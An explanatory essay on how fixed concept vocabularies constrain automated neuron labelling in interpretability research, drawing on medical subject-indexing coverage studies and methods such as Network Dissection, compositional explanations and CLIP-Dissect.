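# How the choice of concept vocabulary limits what automated interpretability can discover

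## How the parts of a neural network get their labels

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the form of these steps, and training on data determines the numbers in them, so nobody writes down what a particular part of the finished network is for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out afterwards. Automated interpretability gives much of this work to a program, which attaches a short, readable description to each internal part. Feldhus and Kopf's *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Every description comes from some stock of words or categories, and that stock limits what the program can report.

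### Activations, units and labels

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for the input or, in a language model, for each word position. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space. Each of the d positions in the list is a neuron.

Neurons are the obvious parts of a neural network to label, but other parts can be labeled too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that can have its own meaning and that yields a single number for each input. This includes neurons and directions in activation space, which are weighted mixtures of neurons. Some newer methods instead label a whole activation at once.

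To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a collection of images or texts, called a probe dataset, through the network and record the unit's response to each item. A labeller (a person, a matching algorithm or a language model) then gives the unit a label, which is a word, phrase or sentence describing what the unit represents.

"Concept" is harder to define. Feldhus and Kopf define it as a human-understandable description of a pattern the model has learned, which rules out concepts that nobody could describe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, and add that it need not have a natural human description. Only this wider definition allows the question of whether networks use concepts that people have no word for. A feature is a structure in activation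 space, often a direction, that corresponds to some concept. Even Barez and colleagues introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts, which brings back the restriction that their definition of a concept avoids.

### Why one neuron responds to many things

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has a small example with two neurons and three colours, whose directions are spaced evenly around a circle: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). The first neuron responds to all three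 colours, and the second rises for green and falls for blue. The readout for red measures how far the activation points along the red direction, and sets negative values to zero. Pure red gives 1, and pure green gives −1/2, which is discarded. But when red and green occur together, the readout for each gives 1/2, half of what it should. The scheme works as long as features seldom occur together, so it suits rare features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that features at right angles to one another, which don't overlap, can also produce neurons that respond to several things, if the features' directions don't line up with the neurons.

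A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. In the version that Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) use in *Discover-then-Name*, it takes an activation $a$, computes from it a much longer list of numbers $z$ with the negative ones set to zero, and rebuilds the activation as a sum of fixed vectors weighted by $z$. Those vectors are the dictionary. Training minimises

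$$\|\hat a - a\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat a$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second makes it costly to use many dictionary entries at once, so each activation comes out as a mixture of a few. Each entry then serves as a unit in place of a neuron, and the hope is that it stands for one thing. Rao and colleagues are careful to say that sparsity does not guarantee this, though in their experiments the entries often did match something a person would recognise.

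### Picking a label from a list

Methods that choose labels from a fixed list, a closed vocabulary, mostly do the same thing underneath. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as a search for the highest-scoring concept. Let u be the unit, V the list of permitted terms, and s(u, c) a score for how well the unit matches concept c, usually measured on the probe dataset. With a threshold τ, below which the method reports nothing, the rule is

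$$\text{label}(u)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_{c\in V}\, s(u,c) & \text{if } \max_{c\in V} s(u,c)\ge \tau\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score differs by method. Network Dissection, the pioneering method for image models, uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the unit responds and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one is true. The same measure works for counts of whole images instead of areas.

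Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to compare scoring methods. The probe dataset has six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), and a neuron responds to the first three. By IoU, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, so this is a pet neuron. Now suppose "pet" were missing from V. With τ at 0.5, the program would label the neuron "dog", which is wrong because the neuron also responds to the cat. With τ at 0.7, it would give no label. A concept outside V therefore gets either a wrong but nearby label or no label, and moving the threshold only trades one for the other. A high score does not guarantee a correct label either. If the method measures recall, here the fraction of the neuron's activating pictures that contain the concept, then "animal" scores 1 and becomes the label.

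Rao and colleagues observed both outcomes in real units. They trained an SAE on activations from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space, and named each unit after whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words pointed in the closest direction. When they deleted "bridge" from the list, two units that responded to bridges became "prague" and "lisbon". Both cities have a prominent bridge, but someone who read the names without the pictures would conclude that the network had learned two European capitals. Rao and colleagues could tell that the names were bad because they had removed the better one themselves, whereas in ordinary use nobody knows which word is missing. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" gave each unit a more exact name than it had started with. In a separate test, they used a dataset's own list of attributes as the vocabulary and discarded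 every unit whose best match fell below a threshold, to allow for concepts that the list lacked.

A larger probe dataset does not help with this. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score of the chosen label falls short of the best score available in V by at most 2r. For the simplest score, accuracy (the share of items on which unit and concept agree), substituting the list's length into their bound gives

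$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|V|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where n is the number of items in the probe dataset and |V| the number of terms. As n grows, r shrinks to zero and the method reliably finds the best term in V, which may still be a bad one. Their other guarantee, that a set of candidate labels will contain the right one with at least a certain probability, assumes at the outset that the right concept is on the list.

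In the same formula, the length of the list is inside a logarithm, so a much longer list carries only a small statistical penalty. With 10,000 items and δ at 0.05, going from 1,000 terms to 20,000 raises r only from about 0.023 to about 0.026.

### Where a vocabulary gets in

Long concept lists are hard to write and hard to run. As *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) points out, users of matching methods either anticipate the possible concepts or fall back on something like the most common English words. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) presents a method that accepts any terms the user supplies, but memory limits how many it can use at once, because the model that locates concepts in each picture produces a score for every term at every position. The user therefore picks a subset of terms for each run, and the results are sensitive to how complete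 that subset is.

Researchers also have to choose which units to label, such as neurons or the entries of a learned dictionary, before they apply any list of concepts. If a network stores a concept along a direction that no neuron or dictionary entry follows, no unit can be given the right label, even if that label is on the list. Learned dictionaries do miss some directions.

The probe dataset limits which labels can be found, much as a vocabulary does. A unit that responds to sarcasm will seem inactive on a collection of weather reports, or will seem to respond to something else. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that really responds to hospital-specific markings. If the markings and the cloudy lungs always appear together in the probe dataset, no score computed on it can distinguish them. Rare concepts cause difficulty even when the concept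 list includes them. A concept present in one item in a thousand appears about ten times in a probe dataset of 10,000. In simulations at that frequency, Yan and colleagues found that some common scores, including recall, had much larger errors than others.

Labels also depend on the labeller's language and habits. Instead of choosing from a fixed list of concepts, a language model can be shown the texts that most excite a unit and asked to describe them in its own words. Feldhus and Kopf treat this as an advance over fixed concept sets, which may miss whatever is new in a model's representations. They also report that the descriptions change with the prompt and with the model that writes them, and are often too broad. They leave open whether such labellers favour simple concepts, like the names of cities, over relational ones, like the agreement of subject and verb. Such a bias would restrict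 labels much as a fixed list does, but nobody could look up what it excludes.

### Subject indexing, an older practice of the same shape

Librarians have long labelled documents from lists. In subject indexing, an indexer examines a document, decides what it is about, and assigns terms from a controlled vocabulary, an authorised list that lets people find everything on a subject under one heading. The documents correspond to units, the authorised list to V, and the indexer to the labeller. If the list lacks a document's subject, the same two outcomes are possible. The indexer files the document under a neighbouring heading or leaves the subject unrecorded, and a searcher who later finds nothing cannot tell from the catalogue whether the library has nothing on that subject.

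An important weakness of the analogy is that an indexer can read the document, but nobody can read an activation directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic introduces a method for turning activations into text, describes activations as long lists of numbers that people cannot easily decode. An indexer can notice that no heading fits and ask for a new one, whereas the labelling rule uses only scores. Indexers can check a disputed heading by rereading the book, but researchers need more probe data to check a label, or an experiment that alters the unit and records what happens to the output. Researchers must also choose where a unit begins and ends, while an indexer receives a book whose limits are already set.

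Measurements of indexing mainly help us judge how a fixed list of terms affects the description of a subject that someone already understands. They are less useful for judging the earlier step of understanding the subject, which is probably much harder for a neural network than for a document. One advantage of a matching algorithm over a human indexer is that it applies its list the same way every time.

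### The argument for concern

Put as an argument, the worry about vocabularies runs like this.

1. Labels come only from V.
2. Some of the concepts a model uses are not in V.
3. Combinations of terms in V do not express those concepts.
4. People who read the labels take an absent label for an absent concept.
5. So labelling gives false reassurance about what is in the model.

Premise 1 is true by definition for any closed vocabulary. It fails if the labeller writes free text, or if a user can add a missing term whenever one is needed. A defender might answer that V is then the whole of English. That keeps premise 1 true, but premise 2 then has to mean that models use concepts for which English has no word.

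In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the claim that machines have some concepts humans lack, and that even a concept that looks shared, such as sentiment, will turn out to differ on inspection. They mostly assume this rather than prove it. They reject the view that the gap will close by itself as models grow, which would mean that a good enough list of human terms would eventually cover the concepts models use. They expect models with superhuman abilities to widen the gap instead.

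Premise 2 is easier to support when it is limited to a particular list. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) looks for neurons that represent visual concepts outside the model's training vocabulary by labelling neurons from a wider list that includes common words. Any neuron it finds this way shows that the training vocabulary was too narrow and that ordinary words were enough to label the missing concept.

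The pet neuron is a reason to doubt premise 3. With "pet" off the list, "dog or cat" fits the six pictures perfectly, though it would no longer fit if the probe dataset included another pet, such as a hamster. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, if at cumbersome length, and they argue for coining new words mainly because long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. They give the example of the Dutch word "gezelligheid", which has no English equivalent, but they explain it in a single English phrase. If machine concepts can be explained in the same way, premise 3 fails in principle. It might still hold in practice, since a labeller has to find the right phrase without already having the concept.

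Premise 4 is about people, so experiments on networks cannot settle it. Auditors can avoid the mistake if they know how many units got no label, or if they treat the labels as a partial catalogue and also test the model's behaviour. But the need to verify that a capability is absent pushes them towards it. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists this among the tasks that most require looking inside a model, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. An auditor who searches a set of labels to verify absence is drawing the inference that premise 4 describes. The survey also lists "false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding" among the field's risks.

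Someone can accept all four premises and still resist the conclusion, because missing concepts cause false reassurance only if they matter. A model might have a private category for some pattern of punctuation, and overlooking it would do no harm. A wrong label can also be close enough. If a unit for some unfamiliar way of misleading people is labeled "lying", an auditor will still look at it. Researchers can also trace how a unit affects the output without having a name for it. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this last approach would be enough, even if it produced a complete map of a model's features and their functions. They point out that biologists have mapped the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone has not given them a meaningful understanding of how it works.

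## Vocabulary coverage: what indexing research measured

It is hard to check how many of a neural network's concepts a given list leaves out, because nobody has an independent inventory of them. The check is fairly easy for medical records and journal articles. Someone who understands the document writes down what it is about in ordinary words, then looks for each concept on the list. Medical librarians and specialists in health data have done this since at least the 1990s.

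What they measure is coverage, the share of the concepts actually present for which the vocabulary has a term. With C for the set of concepts present and V, as before, for the vocabulary,

$$\text{coverage}(V,C)=\frac{|\{c\in C:\ \text{some term in } V \text{ means } c\}|}{|C|}.$$

V can fail to cover a concept in three ways. It may have no term close to the concept. It may have only a broader term, such as "adipose tissue" for abdominal fat. A searcher can still find the item under the broader term, mixed in with everything else there. Or V may have only a related term, which overlaps with the concept without containing it. Schuler, Sedlmayr and Henke (2026), in *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making*, looked for "interests" in SNOMED CT, a large international terminology for patient records. The nearest entry was "Interested", a link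 that a searcher would have to guess.

Coverage figures depend heavily on whether partial matches count. Orphanet, a reference database, lists 6,527 rare disorders. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026) report in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* that 97.4% of these disorders have at least one code in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, but only 6.4% have a code with the same scope as the disorder. For most of the others, Orphanet's staff picked the code of the closest disease they could find.

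### Counting matches in medical terminologies

In the 1990s the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) and a federal health research agency, the AHCPR, ran a national experiment, the Large Scale Vocabulary Test. *Evaluating the coverage of controlled health data terminologies* (Humphreys, McCray and Cheh, 1997) reports the results. Sixty-three participants submitted 41,127 terms that they wanted for health records, using a web page that searched more than 30 vocabularies at once. If the search found no exact match, the participant picked the most closely related concept available. Subject experts then looked for matches that participants had missed. The editors of two of the vocabularies did the same for a random sample of the unmatched terms, and also looked for valid combinations of existing concepts.

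The 30 vocabularies had an exact match for 58% of the terms, only a related concept for 41%, and nothing for 1%. Exact matches ranged from 45% to 71% depending on the medical specialty. The 1% is the least informative of these numbers, because 30 vocabularies will nearly always contain something related.

In most of the partial matches, the available concept was broader than the submitted term. These made up 28% of all submitted terms, and 86% of them shared words with the broader concept and added a qualification, as "severe chest pain" would if the list had only "chest pain". So about a quarter of all submitted terms missed an exact match because of a modifier. *Department of Veterans Affairs, University of Utah consortium participation* (1997) reports a similar view from one group of participants, based on its own 10,538 entries from sources such as patient problem lists at 65 veterans'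 hospitals and nursing notes. It judges the content quite suitable for coding such entries and calls for a way to attach modifiers to root concepts. This supports the earlier doubt about whether a missing term matters when existing terms can be combined, as they often can in medicine.

Pooling the vocabularies also helped a great deal. The best single vocabulary contained 63% of the terms that the pool matched exactly, or about 37% of all the terms submitted.

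Two studies from 2026 measured the coverage of SNOMED CT alone and got very different results. Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues took 2,054 terms from outpatient notes at a Thai hospital for *Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology*. Schuler and colleagues took 189 factors that influence doctors' decisions, such as a patient's preferences or a doctor's workload, from the research literature.

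| Source | Material | Same meaning | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys and colleagues | 41,127 terms for health records | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| *Department of Veterans Affairs, University of Utah consortium participation* | 10,538 clinical entries | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| Tangchitnob and colleagues | 2,054 Thai clinical terms | 85.5% | 12.5% | 2% |
| Schuler and colleagues | 189 influences on decisions | 57% | 24% | 19% |

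The Thai figure is high partly because the researchers kept only terms that occurred often in the notes, and a vocabulary is most likely to include frequent terms. Schuler and colleagues had chosen material that patient records seldom contain. SNOMED CT had some match for 93.3% of their concepts about patients but for only half of those about institutions, such as hospital culture or management. All 35 concepts that it lacked had a candidate in some other vocabulary, but the candidate meant the same thing in only 14 cases. Coverage therefore depends on the material as well as the vocabulary, so a good score on one body of material is weak evidence about another.

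Coverage also depends on who judges whether two terms mean the same thing. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, two people mapped the same 827 terms; one found equivalents for 91.1% of them and the other for 85.0%.

### Literary warrant

Many of the gaps in a controlled vocabulary are deliberate. The usual rule for admitting a term is literary warrant, under which a subject gets a heading once there are enough documents about it. Hjørland (2007), in *Literary warrant (and other kinds of warrant)*, traces the idea to the librarian E. Wyndham Hulme, who set it out in 1911. Hulme decided against using the periodic table as the source of headings for books on inorganic chemistry. Nobody had yet published a monograph on the chemistry of iron or gold, so headings for those elements would have been no use to a library, even if they were scientifically sound.

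Vocabulary editors differ over how much literature a topic needs before it gets its own heading. The Library of Congress tells its cataloguers to create a heading for a distinct topic the first time they meet a work on it. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) is more cautious about Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary it uses to index medical papers. The NLM's *MeSH Vocabulary Changes* gives the example of a species that has attracted interest. Researchers may go on to study its relatives, but the NLM sees little purpose in giving each relative a heading if they have published little about it.

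Any threshold of this kind delays new and rare subjects the most. Suppose an editor wants to see 50 papers before adding a heading. A subject with 100 papers a year qualifies in six months, while one with two papers a year takes 25 years. Even the Library of Congress rule requires one work, so a concept that a neural network uses but nobody has written about would have no warrant under any version. User warrant, an alternative, admits a term because people often ask for it, which doesn't help with a subject that nobody knows to ask about. Rao and colleagues' list of the 20,000 most frequent English words is a crude form of literary warrant, since a word gets onto it only by appearing often in print.

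Berger, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto-principle in rare disease education*, checked 454 of the more common rare diseases against the German edition of ICD-10 and found that the rarer ones were less likely to have their own code. Of the 153 diseases that affect between 1 and 5 people in 10,000, 49% had one, compared with 26% of the 301 that affect between 1 and 9 in 100,000. Coverage also varied with the type of disease: 11 of the 12 skin diseases had their own code, but only one of the 27 eye diseases did.

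Leaving rare things out of a vocabulary is defensible. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of people with a rare disease have one of 149 diseases. A list of those 149 would cover roughly 2% of Orphanet's disorders but 80% of the patients. Patient coverage is what matters for counting patients or planning clinics, but it is much less reassuring to someone using the list to look for something rare.

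Deliberate effort can close such gaps. *Rare diseases in ICD11* reports that in 2013 SNOMED CT had equivalents for 32% of Orphanet's entries and MeSH for 23%. Lucano and colleagues put coverage in July 2025 at 94.8% for SNOMED CT and 41.9% for MeSH, though they counted only individual disorders, so the comparison is rough. SNOMED's editors had gone through Orphanet's disorders together with Orphanet to decide which to include. They could do this because Orphanet had already compiled an independent list of the disorders that should be covered.

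### New headings and old papers

The NLM revises MeSH every year, and *What is all this new MeSH about?* (Nentidis, Krithara and colleagues, 2021) examines where the new headings come from. Before adding a heading, NLM staff look at how indexers already handle the subject, and they may not add one if existing headings identify the literature precisely. They usually name a new heading with the expression that authors writing in English use most.

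MeSH can take a long time to add a heading for a new concept. It had no heading for climate change until 2010. "Big Data" was among the new headings for 2019, according to a London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine blog.

A new heading applies only from the year it appears. The National Library of Medicine's *Annual MEDLINE/PubMed Year-End Processing Activities* gives the example of "Abdominal Fat", which entered MeSH for 2006. In October 2005, a search for those words in PubMed, the NLM's public search site, returned 5,573 papers that already had MeSH headings, none of which would receive the new one. Indexers had been filing papers on abdominal fat under "Adipose Tissue" since 1966, and the old papers stayed there. Anyone who counted papers by heading would conclude that research on abdominal fat began in 2006. The LSHTM blog mentions one exception, in 2019, when the NLM marked older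 systematic reviews as such.

PubMed reduces this problem by also searching the text of each record. A user who types "abdominal fat" without restricting the search to the heading can therefore find older papers whose records contain the phrase.

### Searching by heading and searching by word

If lists have such gaps, searchers might do better to match the words in the documents instead. Cyril Cleverdon tested this at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, in experiments that became the model for later research on search engines. In the second series, in the 1960s, his team indexed 1,400 papers, mostly on aerodynamics, in many ways and compared how well each index retrieved the papers relevant to a set of research questions. Single words taken from the papers did best, ahead of terms from a controlled list. This surprised many librarians, who had assumed that a carefully built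 vocabulary would improve on raw text.

A controlled term groups synonyms and separates different meanings of the same word, which should help searchers. But it discards distinctions the vocabulary does not make, and it works only if the indexer remembered to assign it. Searchers can also combine single words freely, even in ways no editor foresaw. The gains and losses from using controlled terms can therefore easily cancel out.

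Some comparisons on MEDLINE, the NLM's database of medical papers, have favored searching by heading, and others have favored searching for words in the text. Several examples in Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, suggest why many searchers use both methods. A search for the word "diabetes" retrieves studies that mention diabetes only to say that they excluded patients who had it, and a search by heading should not. A paper on the genetics of epilepsy has the heading "Black or African American" although neither its title nor its abstract mentions race; this information was in the full text, which MEDLINE users cannot search. But a paper on support for caregivers of people with vision impairment has no heading for vision impairment, so only a search for the words in its title would find it.

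A unit in a neural network has no such fallback. If its label is missing or too broad, someone has to write a free-form description before anyone can search it.

### What automated indexing leaves out and puts in

Even a complete list of terms does not guarantee a complete index, because a person or program still has to assign the terms to each paper. Since April 2022, a program has done this for nearly all of MEDLINE, and human indexers review only certain sets of papers. MTIA, the version used until April 2024, picked out uncommon or specific terms in a paper's title and abstract and looked up matching MeSH headings. It then collected the headings of similar papers already in the database, ranked all the candidates, and kept the highest-ranked ones.

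Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, who are medical librarians, drew 998 papers that MTIA had indexed in February and March 2023. Two of them read each record independently and wrote down its main concepts before looking at MTIA's headings. They set aside 287 records and assessed 711. In 53% the headings adequately represented the main concepts. In 43.2% at least one significant concept was missing altogether, and in 9.6% MTIA had used a broad heading although MeSH had a more precise one. (Some records had more than one fault.)

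Most of these are not gaps in MeSH. In the 9.6%, a better heading existed by definition. A suitable heading also existed for some of the missing concepts. For example, a paper on a video that teaches families about chronic hives in children had no heading for education, though "Patient Education as Topic" was available. The vocabulary limits which concepts an index can cover, and the finished index can cover far fewer.

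MTIA gave the same paper the heading "Copper", probably because the paper abbreviated chronic urticaria (hives) to CU, which looks like the symbol for the metal. A paper on cauliflower-shaped genital warts got "Brassica", the genus that includes cauliflower. A study of patients without cancer got "Neoplasms". A study of undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia got "Infant, Newborn", probably because MTIA borrows headings from similar papers, and MEDLINE had 275 records on undernutrition in Ethiopian infants but only 26 on older adults. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues found these additions by chance and did not count them, so their study doesn't show how common they are.

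*Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing* (Chen, Bullard and Giustini, 2023) ran an older public version of MTI on 20 papers from 2000 and compared its headings with those of human indexers. For a nursing paper on genetic counselling, the human indexer assigned 13 headings and MTI gave four, omitting "Ethics, Nursing" and "Prejudice" although the abstract stresses ethical and social concerns. For a paper on how nurses organise their work, MTI left out "Nursing" and added "Climate Change", which the abstract mentions only in passing. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the program outdated, but the paper also cites research that found MTI poor at predicting headings that are uncommon in the medical literature. If that holds generally, a rare subject is less likely to have a heading in the vocabulary, and less likely to be assigned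 that heading if it has one.

The NLM has since replaced MTIA with a machine-learning program, MTIX. The NLM reports that MTIX assigns more of the right headings than MTIA did and adds about as few wrong ones. It still does not process the full text.

### Why the gaps are hard to see

One record in the librarians' sample is a Canadian study of flu vaccination after heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. MTIA's headings for it include "Influenza, Human", "Vaccination", "Seasons", "Canada" and "Cross-Sectional Studies", but none for cardiovascular disease. Someone who read only the headings can easily take them for a full and sensible description of the paper. The librarian noticed the omission because they had listed cardiovascular disease before seeing the headings. Omissions like this are harder to notice than an absurd addition such as "Copper". Poor coverage usually shows only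 when someone compares the index with a free description of the same items. All the coverage figures above came from such comparisons, with clinicians' own terms, Orphanet's disorders or the librarians' notes as the independent description.

The comparison covers only concepts that the describer was able to notice. In a trial run, the librarians struggled to identify the main concepts of papers outside clinical medicine, in fields such as genetics, zoology and software development. They therefore allowed themselves to skip such papers, so they have no figures for the subjects they understood least. The 287 records they set aside include both these papers and records that contained too little information.

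## Fixed concept lists for neurons in image models

Nobody can write down what a neuron represents before consulting a list of concepts, so the first automated methods for image models started from labeled concepts. Researchers took pictures in which people had already outlined and named the contents, then looked for neurons that responded to the outlined areas. The vocabulary was limited to what those people had chosen to outline.

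### Matching active areas to outlined ones

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged several collections of annotated pictures into one, called Broden. Broden has about 1,200 concepts, each with an English name. Most are scenes, objects or parts of objects; only 47 are textures and 11 are colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues left out concepts with fewer than ten pictures, a small-scale version of literary warrant. They also removed 29 synonyms they considered too general, such as "machine" for a car.

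They studied convolutional networks, in which a neuron produces a grid of numbers for each picture, one for each area of the picture. Their method has five steps.

1. Run every picture in Broden through the network and record the neuron's grids.
2. Find the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its picture, and count every pixel above that value as active.
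4. Compute the IoU between the active pixels and the outlined pixels of each concept, adding up the pixels of all the pictures before dividing.
5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

A cut-off of 0.04 is very permissive, since two areas of 1,000 pixels each pass if they share only 77. But a much stricter cut-off would reject good labels, because step 2 makes the active area small. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the neuron is active on 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the neuron is active only on that concept. A low score can therefore mean either a bad label or a good label for something large. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many neurons get a label, but not the ranking of the networks they tested.

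Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. They measured how interpretable a layer is by counting the different concepts its neurons match, so a layer full of neurons for unlisted concepts would look uninterpretable.

Bau and colleagues also had people check the labels. For each neuron of a network that recognises places, raters looked at 15 pictures with the active areas highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among neurons for which raters had accepted a description written by a person, they accepted Network Dissection's label for 71% in the highest of five layers, but for only 37% in the lowest. A second group of raters accepted the human descriptions for 91% and 82% of these neurons, respectively. Bau and colleagues attributed the method's poor result in the lowest layer to Broden,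 which had too few colours and textures to match what neurons there respond to. In the fourth layer, Network Dissection gave the label "crosswalk" to a neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

### A pattern that the list lacks

A hypothetical example shows how a label like "crosswalk" can be accepted. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, nearly all of which show a woven pattern in baskets, mats, wicker chairs and some fabrics. The concept list includes "basket" but not "woven pattern".

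| Term | Pixels it covers | Pixels shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket (on the list) | 500 | 200 | 200/1,300, about 0.15 |
| Woven pattern (not on the list) | 1,000 | 900 | 900/1,100, about 0.82 |

The method labels the neuron "basket", although 800 of its 1,000 active pixels are not on baskets. The mistake isn't apparent from the IoU of 0.15, which is almost four times the cut-off and would be unusually high for a real neuron. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) found that the best single-term labels for neurons in the network they examined had an average IoU of 0.059. A reader would have to know that "woven pattern" was a possible label to recognize that 0.15 is poor.

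### Joining terms with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas kept Broden's outlines but let a label combine several terms. They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, with 1,105 concepts to choose from. Even three terms can form about 12 billion formulas, too many to try them all. The program therefore scores each term on its own and keeps the ten best. It joins each of these to every term on the list with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single terms to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms.

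Combining terms is a serious reply to the worry about short lists, as "dog or cat" was for the missing "pet". It clearly works for one neuron, whose single-term label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-term formula joined pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. A reader can see from the formula that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. The list had no term for these, but it had many examples that OR could combine.

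Combinations of terms also distinguish neurons that get the same label when only single terms are allowed. With single terms, 15 of the 512 neurons were labeled "pool table" and 12 were labeled "house". The share of labels that applied to only one neuron rose from 42% with single terms to 97% with three.

Some evidence suggests that such formulas describe more than pixel overlap. One neuron, labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", contributed strongly when the network classified a scene as a swimming hole. The formula implies that blue water should not activate this neuron. When Mu and Andreas recoloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", as did the predictions of several other networks.

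A formula built from a fixed list of concepts can miss what a neuron detects. One neuron has the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at the pictures that activate it and concluded that it detects vertical rails, which the Broden dataset does not annotate. All three things have vertical rails, but the formula doesn't include that concept, and a reader who saw only the formula would probably think the neuron responds to unrelated things. If the neuron does detect rails, the formula will also make wrong predictions. For example, it implies that the neuron won't respond to a picture of a prison cell, when it should respond strongly.

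"Sports field" is a category whose members were on the list, while "vertical rails" is a property that many otherwise unrelated things share. Being woven is also a property of this kind. Suppose the list also has "rug", which covers 400 pixels, 250 of them shared with the neuron and none with "basket". Then "basket OR rug" has an IoU of 450/1,450, or about 0.31. This is about double the score for "basket" alone, but the label still does not include weaving.

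Failures of this kind were common. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the terms in the formula had no obvious connection in meaning, as with the rails. The count of 40 is probably an upper limit, because a neuron counts as meaningful only if the inspector can see what its pictures have in common. If they had not noticed the rails, they would have counted that neuron among the 40.

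Mu and Andreas say that an explanation cannot include a feature missing from the annotated pictures. They also warn against treating a missing explanation as proof that the network lacks a concept or a bias, which is the inference in premise 4 of the argument for concern.

### Replacing the outlines with a word list

Adding a concept to the Broden dataset means outlining it by hand in many images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, which can match images to words. The method needs a set of unlabeled images and a list of words.

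1. CLIP scores every picture against every word, which gives each word a column of numbers, one for each picture.
2. The network under study processes the same pictures, and the program records the neuron's average response to each one. This gives the neuron a column of its own.
3. The neuron gets the word whose column resembles its own most closely, by a measure that gives most weight to the pictures that activate the neuron strongly.

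Adding a term to CLIP-Dissect's concept list requires only typing it, and the default list is the 20,000 most common English words. However, the method doesn't account for where in an image a neuron responds, and a term is useful only to the extent that CLIP can match it to the right images.

Because the concept list is now separate from the pictures, Oikarinen and Weng could change the list and keep the pictures fixed. They used the output neurons of a network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Each neuron stands for one class, so its correct label is known. A separate language model measured how close in meaning each label the method assigned was to the class name, with 1 for a perfect match. The neurons, pictures and method were the same in every row below.

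| List of terms | Average similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

This is the cleanest evidence on how a concept list affects neuron labels. Labels improved slowly as lists grew, and 3,000 common words did no better than Broden's 1,200 or so concepts. The 1,000 correct terms did far better than 20,000 general ones. Part of that advantage comes from having fewer wrong answers to choose from, so the jump to 0.97 overstates the effect of coverage alone. Output neurons are also an easy case because people chose their meanings in advance. Nobody can supply an equivalent list for neurons in the middle of a network.

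In a second test, both methods often missed the correct term even when it was on the list. The network sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene, and Broden had the exact class name for 267 of the output neurons (73%), so the other 98 could not get the right label from it. Among the 267, Network Dissection chose the exact name for 44%, and CLIP-Dissect, with the same list and pictures, chose it for 58%.

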